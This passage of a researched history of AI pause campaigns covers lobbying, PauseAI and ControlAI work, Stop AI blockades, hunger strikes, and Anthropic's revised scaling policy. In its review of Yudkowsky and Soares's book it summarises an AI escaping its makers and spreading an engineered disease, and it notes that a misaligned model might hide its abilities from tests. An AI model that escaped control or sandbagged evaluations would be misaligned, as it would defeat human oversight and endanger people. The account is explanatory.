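Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $230 billion on capital projects in 2024, much of it on data centres, and planned to spend more than $300 billion in 2025. On 21 January 2025 Altman stood beside Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Each commitment adds to the number of investors, builders, chipmakers and local politicians who would lose money if training stopped.

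The day before, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests. DeepSeek said the final training run for R1's base model cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and the purchase of chips. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

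R1 weakened the case for a pause. Many people in Washington had assumed that China was years behind, which would have left time to be careful, but R1 made the American lead look like months. It also suggested that developers could build strong models with less computation than people had thought, so a compute threshold would have to be lower and inspections more intrusive.

Campaigners could have drawn the opposite lesson. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that American chip restrictions, rather than money, were his company's problem, which suggests that controlling chips does slow developers down. And if neither the United States nor China can keep a long lead, racing provides less security and a treaty becomes more attractive. Few politicians made these arguments in early 2025.

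But R1 appeared too late to have started the decline. Tyler Cowen had said eight months earlier that the safety movement was past its peak, and Gavin Newsom had vetoed California's safety bill in September 2024. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the day DeepSeek released R1, so the release almost certainly didn't prompt him. R1 may have hardened attitudes at the Paris summit three weeks later, though JD Vance already thought regulation was a mistake.

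Rivalry and investment in general began early enough to explain the decline. The United States had restricted chip exports to China since 2022, and the Senate's roadmap of May 2024 put public money for AI research ahead of limits on it. But by 2026 the sums invested were larger and Chinese developers were still close behind, and the calls returned anyway. Rivalry and investment therefore explain why governments wouldn't agree to a halt better than they explain why people stopped proposing one. These pressures may also have shaped the later proposals, since many of the calls of 2026 were for pacing, which means slowing frontier development without stopping it.

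### Lobbying and campaign money

According to OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in American politics, 158 organisations lobbied the federal government on AI in 2022, about 450 in 2023 and about 650 in 2024. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. These are small amounts for companies of their size, but the disclosures leave out advertising, most state-level lobbying, and the free private access that a famous chief executive gets.

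By 2024 the safety movement also had substantial funding, at least outside the protests. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, points out that Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruist causes, gave the RAND Corporation $10.5 million in 2023 for work on AI governance and about $15 million to small AI policy groups in 2024. Each sum is several times what OpenAI reported spending on federal lobbyists. But grants for research and fellowships don't buy the same thing as lobbying, and most of the groups that received them weren't asking for a pause.

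Campaign money explains the decline less well. The industry's largest political fund, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By then Washington had already turned away from safety rules, and worry about extinction was rising again. Elon Musk, the biggest donor in the 2024 election, spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans. But he had signed the March 2023 letter and supported California's bill, so his spending is hard to describe as an industry campaign against safety rules.

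Lobbying probably mattered most to particular laws. The clearest case is the California bill that Newsom vetoed after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, though nobody knows whether he would have signed it otherwise. One would expect such a veto when most voters agree with a measure but don't choose candidates based on it, because companies that care much more about it can then have more influence than the public. But lobbying fails the second check as an explanation of the wider decline, even more plainly than investment does, because the industry had far more political money in 2026.

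### Promises in place of a pause

Politicians who took the danger seriously in 2023 soon had ways to act on it without halting development. They could collect voluntary pledges from companies, set up a safety institute, sign a declaration, and meet again in six months. Companies could point to conditional pauses they had designed themselves. Anyone who then called for a halt had to explain why these measures weren't enough, when most of them had not yet been tried.

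The order of events fits this explanation. The pledges, the institutes and the Bletchley summit all came in the second half of 2023, before official interest faded. By that autumn even the letter's organisers had turned to the summit and to safety standards.

The events of 2026 are also consistent with this explanation. Britain and the United States had by then removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names, and Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause that year. If milder measures had been reducing demand for stronger ones, that demand should have returned as the milder measures weakened.

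This evidence is still circumstantial. No government was about to adopt a pause when the alternatives arrived, so none can have abandoned one because of them. Many officials would say they never saw the institutes as a substitute for anything. PauseAI accepted none of these measures as enough. If support did shift from a pause to the alternatives, it shifted among the larger number of people who were worried but had no fixed idea of what to do, and nobody surveyed them about it.

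### The campaigns' own weaknesses

The harshest criticism of the campaigners came from Landau-Taylor on 31 January 2025. He had known leading figures in the movement for more than a decade, and he thought their strategy could not work even if they were right about the danger.

One critic complained that people worried about extinction from AI didn't agree on what they wanted. They disagreed about whether safety tests that every model must pass would help or give false comfort, and about whether to use export controls to keep America ahead of China or seek a treaty with it. He wrote that they were united by the belief that "Something Must Be Done". The one thing most of them supported was slowing AI "to buy time", but he thought they had never explained what the time was for. He believed American institutions were getting worse, so an extra five or ten years would leave a less competent government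 in charge when the critical moment came.

He also argued that warnings about AI had sped up its development. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute. Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an early Future of Life Institute letter on AI safety and helped found OpenAI months later. Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. In 2013, Landau-Taylor asked two leaders of the movement whether publicity might inspire people to build the AI the movement feared. Both agreed that it might, and neither gave him a reason to think the benefits would outweigh that risk. He predicted that an American government convinced by the warnings would, like the entrepreneurs, pursue AI itself, taking over the research and running it for military purposes.

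Landau-Taylor's history is largely sound, but his argument about time has a gap. Most people who want to slow AI want the time for alignment research, and he barely discusses the fact that research results accumulate even while governments decay. His other main premise is that nobody can predict when superintelligence will arrive, but this doesn't help him much, because not knowing when an asteroid will hit is no reason to delay building a defence. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion, also headed *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, agreed that safety leaders had blundered, and singled out the attempt to remove Altman. But the contributor expected a dangerous technology to cause smaller accidents before a fatal one. Slower progress would then leave more time to learn from them, though Yudkowsky would not count on such warnings.

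The essay also doesn't describe a decline. Eleven days after Trump revoked Biden's order, Landau-Taylor still thought the movement's "trajectory to power" seemed solid, and he was explaining why it would fail once it had power. His forecast about Washington was half right. The government did back AI in 2025, but Vance and his colleagues did so while dismissing the warnings, not because they believed them.

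In May 2023, when the press and politicians were most interested, the campaigns were already small and divided, and many worried insiders worked for the companies that protesters wanted to stop. These weaknesses can't explain why the attention later went away, though they can explain why campaigners didn't turn it into law.

The letter's six-month limit was a flaw that took effect at a known time. The letter gave no clear condition for ending or extending the pause, so its main demand expired in September 2023 and supporters had nothing to renew. The division between insiders and outsiders had also narrowed by 2026, when company staff were themselves calling for a pause. That fits the second check, although the staff's change of view is better seen as part of the revival than as its cause.

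### The issue-attention cycle

In a 1972 essay on environmental concern, *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs argued that most public problems go through the same five stages. At first only specialists care. Then some event alarms the public, and people are confident that they can solve the problem. In the third stage they discover what a solution would require, and that many of them benefit from the problem's cause. Interest then declines as people become discouraged or bored, or as another issue alarms them. In the last stage the problem gets little attention, but the agencies created at the height of concern keep operating, and public interest occasionally returns.

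Downs thought a problem was especially likely to go through this cycle if most people weren't suffering from it, if its causes benefited many people or a powerful few, and if it had stopped being exciting to read about. Extinction by AI easily meets all three conditions. Nobody has suffered from it, hundreds of millions of people find chatbots useful, and reports that a famous scientist is frightened become less interesting with repetition.

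Much of the story matches Downs's stages. ChatGPT and GPT-4 caused the alarm, the Bletchley summit was the confident phase, politicians noticed the costs in 2024, and the institutes kept testing models after the headlines stopped. Searches fell sooner than his order of stages would suggest, but the drop is easy to explain, since curiosity about any new subject tends to fade. The return of the calls in 2026 also fits.

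Downs's cycle would fit almost any history of public attention, because he gave no length for any stage and a problem in the last stage may or may not come back. The cycle describes a common pattern, but an explanation still has to identify what started the cycle again.

Polls give little support to the more definite claim that jobs, children's safety and data centres took extinction's place. People do worry more about nearer harms. In YouGov's poll of March 2025, 77 per cent were concerned about AI replacing human jobs and 85 per cent about deepfakes, compared with 37 per cent about extinction. But the share of workers who feared they would lose their own job or hours because of AI was 35 per cent in March 2024, 28 per cent in December 2024 and 35 per cent in June 2025, so it dipped and recovered along with worry about extinction. If one fear had been replacing the other, they should have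 moved in opposite directions. Rethink Priorities also found that people who agreed with warnings about one kind of AI danger tended to agree with warnings about others, much as Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest.

The lawsuits over chatbots and children and the disputes over data centres also came too late to have pushed extinction off the front page. The best-known lawsuits began in October 2024, and data centres became a widespread election issue only in 2025. These subjects may have kept extinction off the front page for longer, because newspapers and legislatures can deal with fewer subjects at once than people can keep in mind.

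### Ranking the explanations

The best explanation is that attention faded for lack of alarming news. It combines the sounder parts of two others, Downs's cycle and the absence of a catastrophe, and is the only one that accounts for the early drop in searches, the slow fall in worry and the later return. The two parts are nearly impossible to separate because both predict less interest in quiet times and more after a shock. They differ slightly over the first half of 2025, when worry rose without a disaster, which fits the news cycle better than the idea that the models' record reassured people.

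The second-strongest explanation is that promises and institutes took the place of a pause. It passes both checks and explains why even sympathetic politicians didn't take one up, but nobody has direct evidence that the substitution changed a decision.

Investment in AI and rivalry with China rank third. They probably did more than anything else to make a halt unacceptable to governments, but they rank no higher because both were even stronger when the calls returned. Lobbying ranks below them because its visible effects are on individual bills and most of the campaign money came late. The campaigners' weakness ranks last as a cause of the decline, though it may be a large part of why they had won so little before then.

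The six explanations leave out another cause, the 2024 American election. Trump had promised to revoke Biden's order, and he won an election in which AI hardly figured. His voters hadn't asked for faster AI. In a mid-2026 poll for The Economist, 66 per cent of Republicans and 71 per cent of Democrats thought it was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). The election explains the suddenness of Washington's turn better than a slow change in public mood would. It was probably not the only cause, because in Britain Labour had come to power promising binding rules for the most powerful models and still took "safety" out of the name of its AI institute in February 2025. But British ministers also had reason to please the new administration, so the American election may have influenced that decision too.

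Trump's return to office, the Stargate announcement, the release of DeepSeek's R1 and the Paris summit all fell within about three weeks. Each gave politicians a reason to talk about opportunity rather than danger, and no poll or count of news articles is detailed enough to separate their effects.

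## Protests and demands for a ban, 2024 to 2025

The campaigners carried on while politicians and newspapers were losing interest. Their best-known demand went from a six-month pause in 2023 to a ban on superintelligence with no end date by the end of 2025. Much of their work in between consisted of small protests and private meetings with legislators, which drew little public attention.

### PauseAI's growth

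PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, was still holding small protests a year later. The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* reports that dozens of people protested in San Francisco in early 2024, partly because OpenAI had dropped its ban on military uses of its models. That May, shortly before the Seoul summit, PauseAI members demonstrated in 13 countries.

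Turnout grew most clearly in London. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review by the British branch's main organiser, says the branch's largest protest before spring 2025 drew fewer than 50 people. Foot's *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* reports that the group expected more than 100 outside Google DeepMind's office in June 2025. PauseAI later called that protest its biggest yet. On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta to demand that the companies' chief executives publicly support a pause.

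The organiser estimates that attendance has doubled roughly every seven months. A handful of protests is weak evidence of a trend, and the last was a joint march with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harm AI already does. Pull the Plug supplied about as many marchers as PauseAI, so PauseAI's own turnout may have risen only from about 100 to 150. The organiser also imagines a million people marching in Westminster. That would take almost seven years at the estimated rate, though the organiser expects a serious AI accident to bring people out much sooner.

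The joint march brought together two camps that had been at odds since 2023, when Timnit Gebru and her co-authors attacked the pause letter for ignoring present harms. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* quotes Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, telling the crowd that they disagreed about many things but had all reached the same conclusion, to "slow down".

PauseAI's international organisation says it has spent less than $600,000 since 2023, about a third of what OpenAI reported spending on federal lobbying in 2024 alone. It has groups in more than 15 countries, and in December 2025 a small paid team took over from a loose leadership of about 20 people. The American branch, under Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation. Fortune names the Future of Life Institute as PauseAI's largest single funder. The British branch costs about £100,000 a year, and in spring 2026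 it had only enough money to last until the end of June.

The branch had its most visible success with politicians when it asked for something more modest than a pause. At Seoul, Google had promised to test its models rigorously and be open about the results. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, PauseAI could find no testing report. That August, 63 British politicians signed the group's open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accusing the company of breaking its promise. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without letting the British government's AI Security Institute test it beforehand, but a couple of months after the letter it let the institute test Gemini 3 Pro before release. The organiser hints that the letter helped, and it may have, but Google also had other reasons to stay on good terms with the institute.

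### ControlAI's meetings with legislators

ControlAI, where Andrea Miotti had worked on the 2023 plan for a single international AI laboratory, went directly to legislators. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes more than 150 meetings with British legislators and their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. The group started with no contacts in Parliament. The first staffers and MPs who saw its campaign statement warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

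The campaign's first ten signatures took a great deal of work. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and further signatures came more easily. By May 2026 the campaign had 125 supporters, 93 of them in the two houses at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The Westminster group included about 46 of the 650 MPs.

The statement these legislators supported cites the experts' warning about extinction, says that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and asks Britain to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It does not call for a ban. Labour had promised the regulation before the 2024 election, so the Labour MPs who supported the statement were asking their own government to keep its word. In December 2025, when the number of supporters passed 100, the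 government replied that existing rules were sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. ControlAI raised the idea of a prohibition once legislators knew the subject better, and some MPs called for one in debates that month. A group of MPs later tabled an amendment, written with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an emergency.

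Two members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI, compared the campaign with eight others in Britain. They calculate that it recruited 94 legislators a year with about three staff working on Parliament. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, recruited 45 a year, and a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership recruited 87. They acknowledge a conflict of interest, and their choice of start date somewhat inflates ControlAI's rate. They count from December 2024, but García Martínez was already asking for signatures in September. Counting from September gives 75 a year, which is still fast for a subject few legislators had considered.

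About half of the politicians who had not already signed did so after a meeting. By contrast, the more than 10,000 emails that ControlAI's British subscribers sent to politicians produced an estimated five to ten signatures. Many legislators had apparently ignored extinction risk because nobody had explained it to them, not only because few voters make AI a priority. But signing a statement is much easier for a politician than voting for a ban over the objections of a government that wants investment in AI. At a conference PauseAI held in the European Parliament in February 2026, one member told the organisers that she agreed with them but needed more public support.

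The group had also begun work abroad. In about nine months, a single employee met 100 Canadian legislators, and one or two people in Washington briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices.

### Stop AI's blockades

Two former PauseAI members, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to break the law to stop AI development. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Fortune. In 2024 the two men founded Stop AI in Oakland, California.

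Stop AI demanded a permanent worldwide ban on artificial general intelligence. PauseAI would allow training to resume once someone could guarantee safety, but Kirchner thought nobody could prove that a system smarter than people would stay safe forever. If he was right, a pause that ended only with such a proof would also be permanent.

Stop AI announced a sit-in at OpenAI's entrance for 21 October 2024. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a post by one of the group's organisers, includes the group's claim that a few people could "very easily" stop the development of such systems by repeatedly blocking offices and data centres. The organiser was more cautious, and hoped that a blockade would annoy OpenAI and attract attention, and that many other communities would then join in. The organiser's view is more believable, since a company whose staff can work from home loses little when someone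 blocks its door.

On Saturday 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters, which was closed for the weekend, and sat down in front of them. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police told them they could continue protesting on the public pavement a few feet away, but they refused to move. KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reports three arrests.

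The defendants admitted blocking the doors and wanted a trial for the publicity. One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, had taught computer science at a San Francisco college for more than 40 years. She said in KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* that she saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, and asked what anyone else would do if they believed that. In November 2025 a member of the defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a theatre, which made national news. A court cancelled the subpoena the next month.

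Only Kaufmyn had stood trial by the summer of 2026. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Stuart Russell testified as an expert witness. The jury convicted her on all four counts, though the judge dismissed one over free-speech concerns. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she was sentenced to 14 days and would serve seven. She went to jail on 14 August 2026 and is believed to be the first person imprisoned for an anti-AI protest, according to International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026).

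The trial attracted less attention than Stop AI had hoped. About 20 supporters attended the press conference on the trial's first day, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came. The group has since begun demonstrating outside City Hall, because Kaufmyn thinks it is up to politicians to stop the companies.

By then Stop AI had lost Kirchner, one of its founders. In November 2025, by the group's account in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, he assaulted a member who refused him access to the group's funds, and made statements renouncing nonviolence. Stop AI expelled him and warned the police that he might be dangerous to AI developers. On 21 November callers told the police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company locked the offices down. Techdirt reports that OpenAI advised staff to remove their badges when leaving and avoid clothes with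 its logo. Kirchner missed a court hearing the same day, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. No attack took place. He was still missing in July 2026, and at her press conference Kaufmyn asked him on camera to get in touch.

### The hunger strikes

In September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He wanted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge the danger and call for an end to AI development. Amodei did not respond, and Reichstadter stopped after 30 days, saying that his body was starting to shut down.

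A few days later, Michaël Trazzi started another hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi stopped after about a week for medical reasons, and Sheremet stopped after about two weeks. Trazzi had made a documentary about SB 1047, the California AI safety bill, and PauseAI screened it in the British Parliament that October.

Trazzi made a much smaller demand than Reichstadter, who was asking Amodei to give up his company's main business. Amodei was unlikely to do that, however much public sympathy Reichstadter won. Trazzi wanted Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies agreed to do the same. This promise would have required nothing of DeepMind unless its rivals stopped too, and it would have given them some of the confidence necessary for a shared pause. Hassabis did not make it during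 the strike.

### Whether disruption helps

PauseAI and Stop AI disagreed about whether breaking the law would win people over or put them off. Neither had much evidence of its own, but researchers had studied the question in other movements.

Extreme protest tactics, such as blocking roads or damaging property, attract press coverage but can reduce support for a movement, so activists may have to choose between attention and popularity. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff called this "the activist's dilemma" in a 2020 paper. In six experiments, about 3,400 people read about protests by several movements, including Black Lives Matter and animal rights campaigners. Extreme tactics made participants support the movement less, largely because they saw the protesters as immoral and unlike themselves.

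An unpopular group can still help its more moderate allies. A 2022 study by Willer, Feinberg and Brent Simpson found that people supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Radical aims alone did not have this effect. A 2024 study in *Nature Sustainability* found something similar outside the laboratory. It surveyed more than 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway for several days. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate organisation.

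This gives Stop AI a reasonable argument, because its blockades might have made PauseAI look moderate even if most people disliked the blockades themselves. However, nearly everyone in Britain had heard of Just Stop Oil, whereas almost no reporters came to Stop AI's press conference. People also have to be able to tell the two groups apart, and the names are so similar that the public may blame PauseAI for what Stop AI does.

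Both AI groups reject violence, and the evidence supports them. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s and found that peaceful ones raised the Democratic vote in nearby counties by about two percentage points, especially when police or mobs attacked the marchers. Violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans and probably helped Richard Nixon win the presidency in 1968.

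Critics of the campaigners think that rejecting violence is not enough. In April 2026 a man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, none of which explicitly called for violence, according to the group. Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Fortune that constant talk of imminent extinction could radicalise anxious young people even if nobody advocated an attack. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against grouping peaceful campaigners with people who want to destroy technology, and thought that ignoring their concerns could feed resentment. Weiss-Blatt may be right that such talk can radicalise people, but if the danger is real, campaigners can't be expected to keep quiet about it. Stop AI's Valerie Sizemore thought the attack made peaceful organising more important, because organising gave frightened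 people something else to do.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025, during the hunger strikes. It became a US bestseller and brought the argument of Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME essay to many more readers. Their case rests on four claims.

Yudkowsky and Soares first argue that training a superintelligence would leave it with goals nobody chose. They compare training with evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food. As a result, humans like sweetness so much that they invented sucralose, a sweetener with almost no energy. Nobody could have predicted sucralose from the process that produced the taste for it, and they think the goals of a trained AI will be just as hard to predict.

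Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that a superintelligence pursuing such goals would leave no room for people, since very few of the goals it might have would be best achieved by keeping billions of humans alive and well, and that people could not stop it. They don't claim to know how it would win a conflict, but they are confident that it would, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess program without foreseeing how. In the middle of the book, they tell a story about an AI called Sable that escapes its makers and spreads an engineered disease, which they present as only one possibility.

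The last claim, which Yudkowsky had already made in 2023, is that engineers will not get a second chance. The book compares a superintelligence to a space probe, which nobody can reach for repairs after launch.

The book's title is justified only if all four claims are nearly certain. A reader who gives each claim an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, gets a 41 per cent chance of extinction if anyone builds superintelligence. That is far below the certainty of "everyone dies", but still a strong reason not to build it. Many reviewers who rejected the title as overconfident did not address this weaker conclusion.

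Reviews were sharply divided. The actor Stephen Fry and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, endorsed the book, and Scott Alexander reviewed it sympathetically, though he found the Sable story unconvincing. In the New York Times, Stephen Marche complained about its parables and compared it to a Scientology manual. Adam Becker argued in The Atlantic that Yudkowsky and Soares had not shown that superintelligence was coming at all, and that such talk served the AI industry. Critics had made much the same charge against the 2023 letter.

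The more useful criticism came from people who already took the risk seriously. The philosopher William MacAskill objected to the comparison with evolution because AI developers, unlike evolution, can look ahead, examine their products and test them in unusual situations. He also argued that an AI with slightly wrong goals might be willing to cooperate with people instead of fighting them. His first point weakens the analogy considerably, but it depends on tests that a capable system cannot recognize as tests, and Anthropic had admitted in its policy that a misaligned model might hide its abilities from some tests.

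Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine Asterisk, thought the argument that humanity gets only one chance depended on AI improving in a sudden leap, an assumption the book did little to defend. If abilities grow gradually, people can learn from systems that are dangerous but not yet unbeatable. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that even with gradual progress, some system will be the first that is able to win. That is true, but experience with the system just before it would be much more useful if progress were gradual. Yann LeCun and Yudkowsky had disagreed about the same thing in 2023.

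The book ends with a call for a worldwide halt. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and they would also ban publishing research that makes powerful AI easier to build. As in the 2023 essay, states would have to be ready to destroy a rogue data centre if diplomacy failed. In November their institute, MIRI, published the draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, which puts these ideas into legal language. Its limit of 16 H100 chips is twice the book's, but both limits are low enough that anyone wanting a large computing cluster would face inspection. Neither the United States nor China took up the treaty in 2025, and the American government spent the year removing restrictions on AI.

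### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published a new, shorter and stricter demand on 22 October 2025. The Statement on Superintelligence asks for a ban on developing superintelligence, to stay in force until scientists have reached a broad consensus that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and lists human extinction among the dangers.

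| | Letter of March 2023 | Statement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Training any system more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence |
| Duration | At least six months | No end date |
| Condition for lifting | None clearly stated; new systems should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support |
| Who must act | AI laboratories, then governments if they fail | Nobody named; a prohibition implies governments |
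| Extinction | Not mentioned | Named in the preamble |
| Signatories by August 2026 | 31,810 | More than 134,000 |

The statement had no time limit, which fixed a flaw in the institute's first demand, and it shifted the burden of proof to developers. But its target was narrower. The letter would have stopped work on the next generation of models at once, whereas a company could accept the statement and still train models well beyond GPT-4, as long as they fell short of superintelligence.

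The statement had gained more than four times as many signatures in ten months as the letter had in over three years. An online signature takes seconds, so this is better evidence of the campaign's reach than of a deep change in opinion. The range of signatories was more striking than their number. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Wozniak, as well as Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Prince Harry, the musician will.i.am and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao also signed. People in Washington had been treating AI safety as a concern of the left, and Bannon's support made that view harder to maintain.

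The chief executives of the leading AI companies did not sign. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety had asked Altman, Hassabis and Amodei only to agree that extinction was a serious risk, and all three did. Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter, did not sign this time.

Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, objected that nobody could turn such a vague statement into policy. The signatories had not said how to measure superintelligence, how many scientists make a consensus or how much public support is enough. A developer can work out before a training run whether it will exceed a compute threshold, but can't know whether it will produce superintelligence, and could always say it was only building a better programmer. Ball also thought the first condition was circular. If scientists can't agree that superintelligence is safe until they have studied one, somebody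 has to build one first, and governments might end up giving that power to a single body.

Stuart Russell replied that the proposal was a demand for adequate safety measures before companies build a technology that their own leaders say could cause human extinction, and not really a ban, or even a moratorium in the usual sense. The institute meant the statement to show how many people opposed the race to superintelligence, not to serve as a law. More detailed proposals already existed, including MIRI's.

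Russell's reply answers part of the objection, because a vague condition can still be plainly unmet. Enough researchers in the AI Impacts survey had seen a serious risk of a disaster as bad as extinction that nobody could claim a consensus on safety in 2025, under any definition. The definition of consensus would matter only once researchers were close to agreement. But the target of the ban has to be defined from the start, because a regulator must know which training runs to forbid. Any law based on the statement would therefore need a compute threshold or similar limit, and the signatories would have to agree on how low to set it.

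## Company staff and politicians take up the call, January to August 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training if its models' capabilities outpaced its precautions. Five months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a letter asking the US government to help make a coordinated slowdown possible. The company's reasoning was much the same both times: a developer that stops alone falls behind its competitors without removing the danger.

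### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

In the 2023 version of its policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind. In the third major version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company kept its existing safeguards but turned most of the stricter future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally," it wrote.

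Anthropic would still delay a model in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic had such a model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would wait until it could make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe was contained, or until it lost its lead. If every competitor with such a model could already make that case, Anthropic would wait until its own precautions were as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies in a close race against careless rivals, the situation that worries people most.

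The old promise was also weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, that the 2023 policy had an exception for extreme emergencies, and that Anthropic widened it in 2024 so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic has since moved from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals were lax to looser ones that it will tighten if rivals tighten theirs, or if it is well ahead.

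Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests had not produced the clear warnings the policy depended on. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low. But even an extensive laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. The federal government cared more about competitiveness than safety. Later stages of the policy also seemed to require security against the best-equipped government hackers, and RAND had described some of that security as "currently not possible".

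Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thought that meeting the higher standards in time could mean pausing for years, and that this put pressure on the company's risk assessments. Staff who knew that declaring a threshold crossed might halt the business had a reason to find that it had not been. Campaigners had objected to companies judging themselves in 2023, and now a senior employee was describing the same problem. Karnofsky also feared that if Anthropic stopped on ambiguous evidence, people would think it was raising a false alarm. He did not rule out a lone pause as a future warning, but he didn't want to be bound to one.

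Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure* linked the change to the company's then-ongoing dispute with the US military. The dispute is unlikely to be the main cause, since Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year.

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic's staff had described the old one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their complaints in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had once rebuked a critic by saying that the conditions for a pause were "very clear", replied that they had been clear and that he had never said they would not change. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and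 that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He still wanted the company held to account for breaking a promise, while Eliezer Yudkowsky said he had never believed in that promise.

METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped design the original framework. Its director, Chris Painter, liked the new public risk reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to favor it, in particular because they thought the reports and a new public list of safety goals would make the company more open. They were also less worried about losing the promise because they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause. But they feared that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks would copy the weaker promise and leave out the reports.

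Anthropic's argument is sound but incomplete. In the game described earlier, a player whose rival keeps racing does worse by stopping. But this was just as true in September 2023, when the company accepted praise for a promise it now considers a mistake. The argument also omits the reversal's effect on trust. Players in that game pause only if they trust each other to stop, and Anthropic had just shown how easily a company can take back its word, so outsiders would have to check any shared pause.

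### Unions, religious groups and campaigners

In March more than 40 organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. They included the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI, along with the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. The Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association also endorsed it, as did parents' groups, consumer advocates and campaigners against online hate. The endorsers included both the conservative-leaning Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America.

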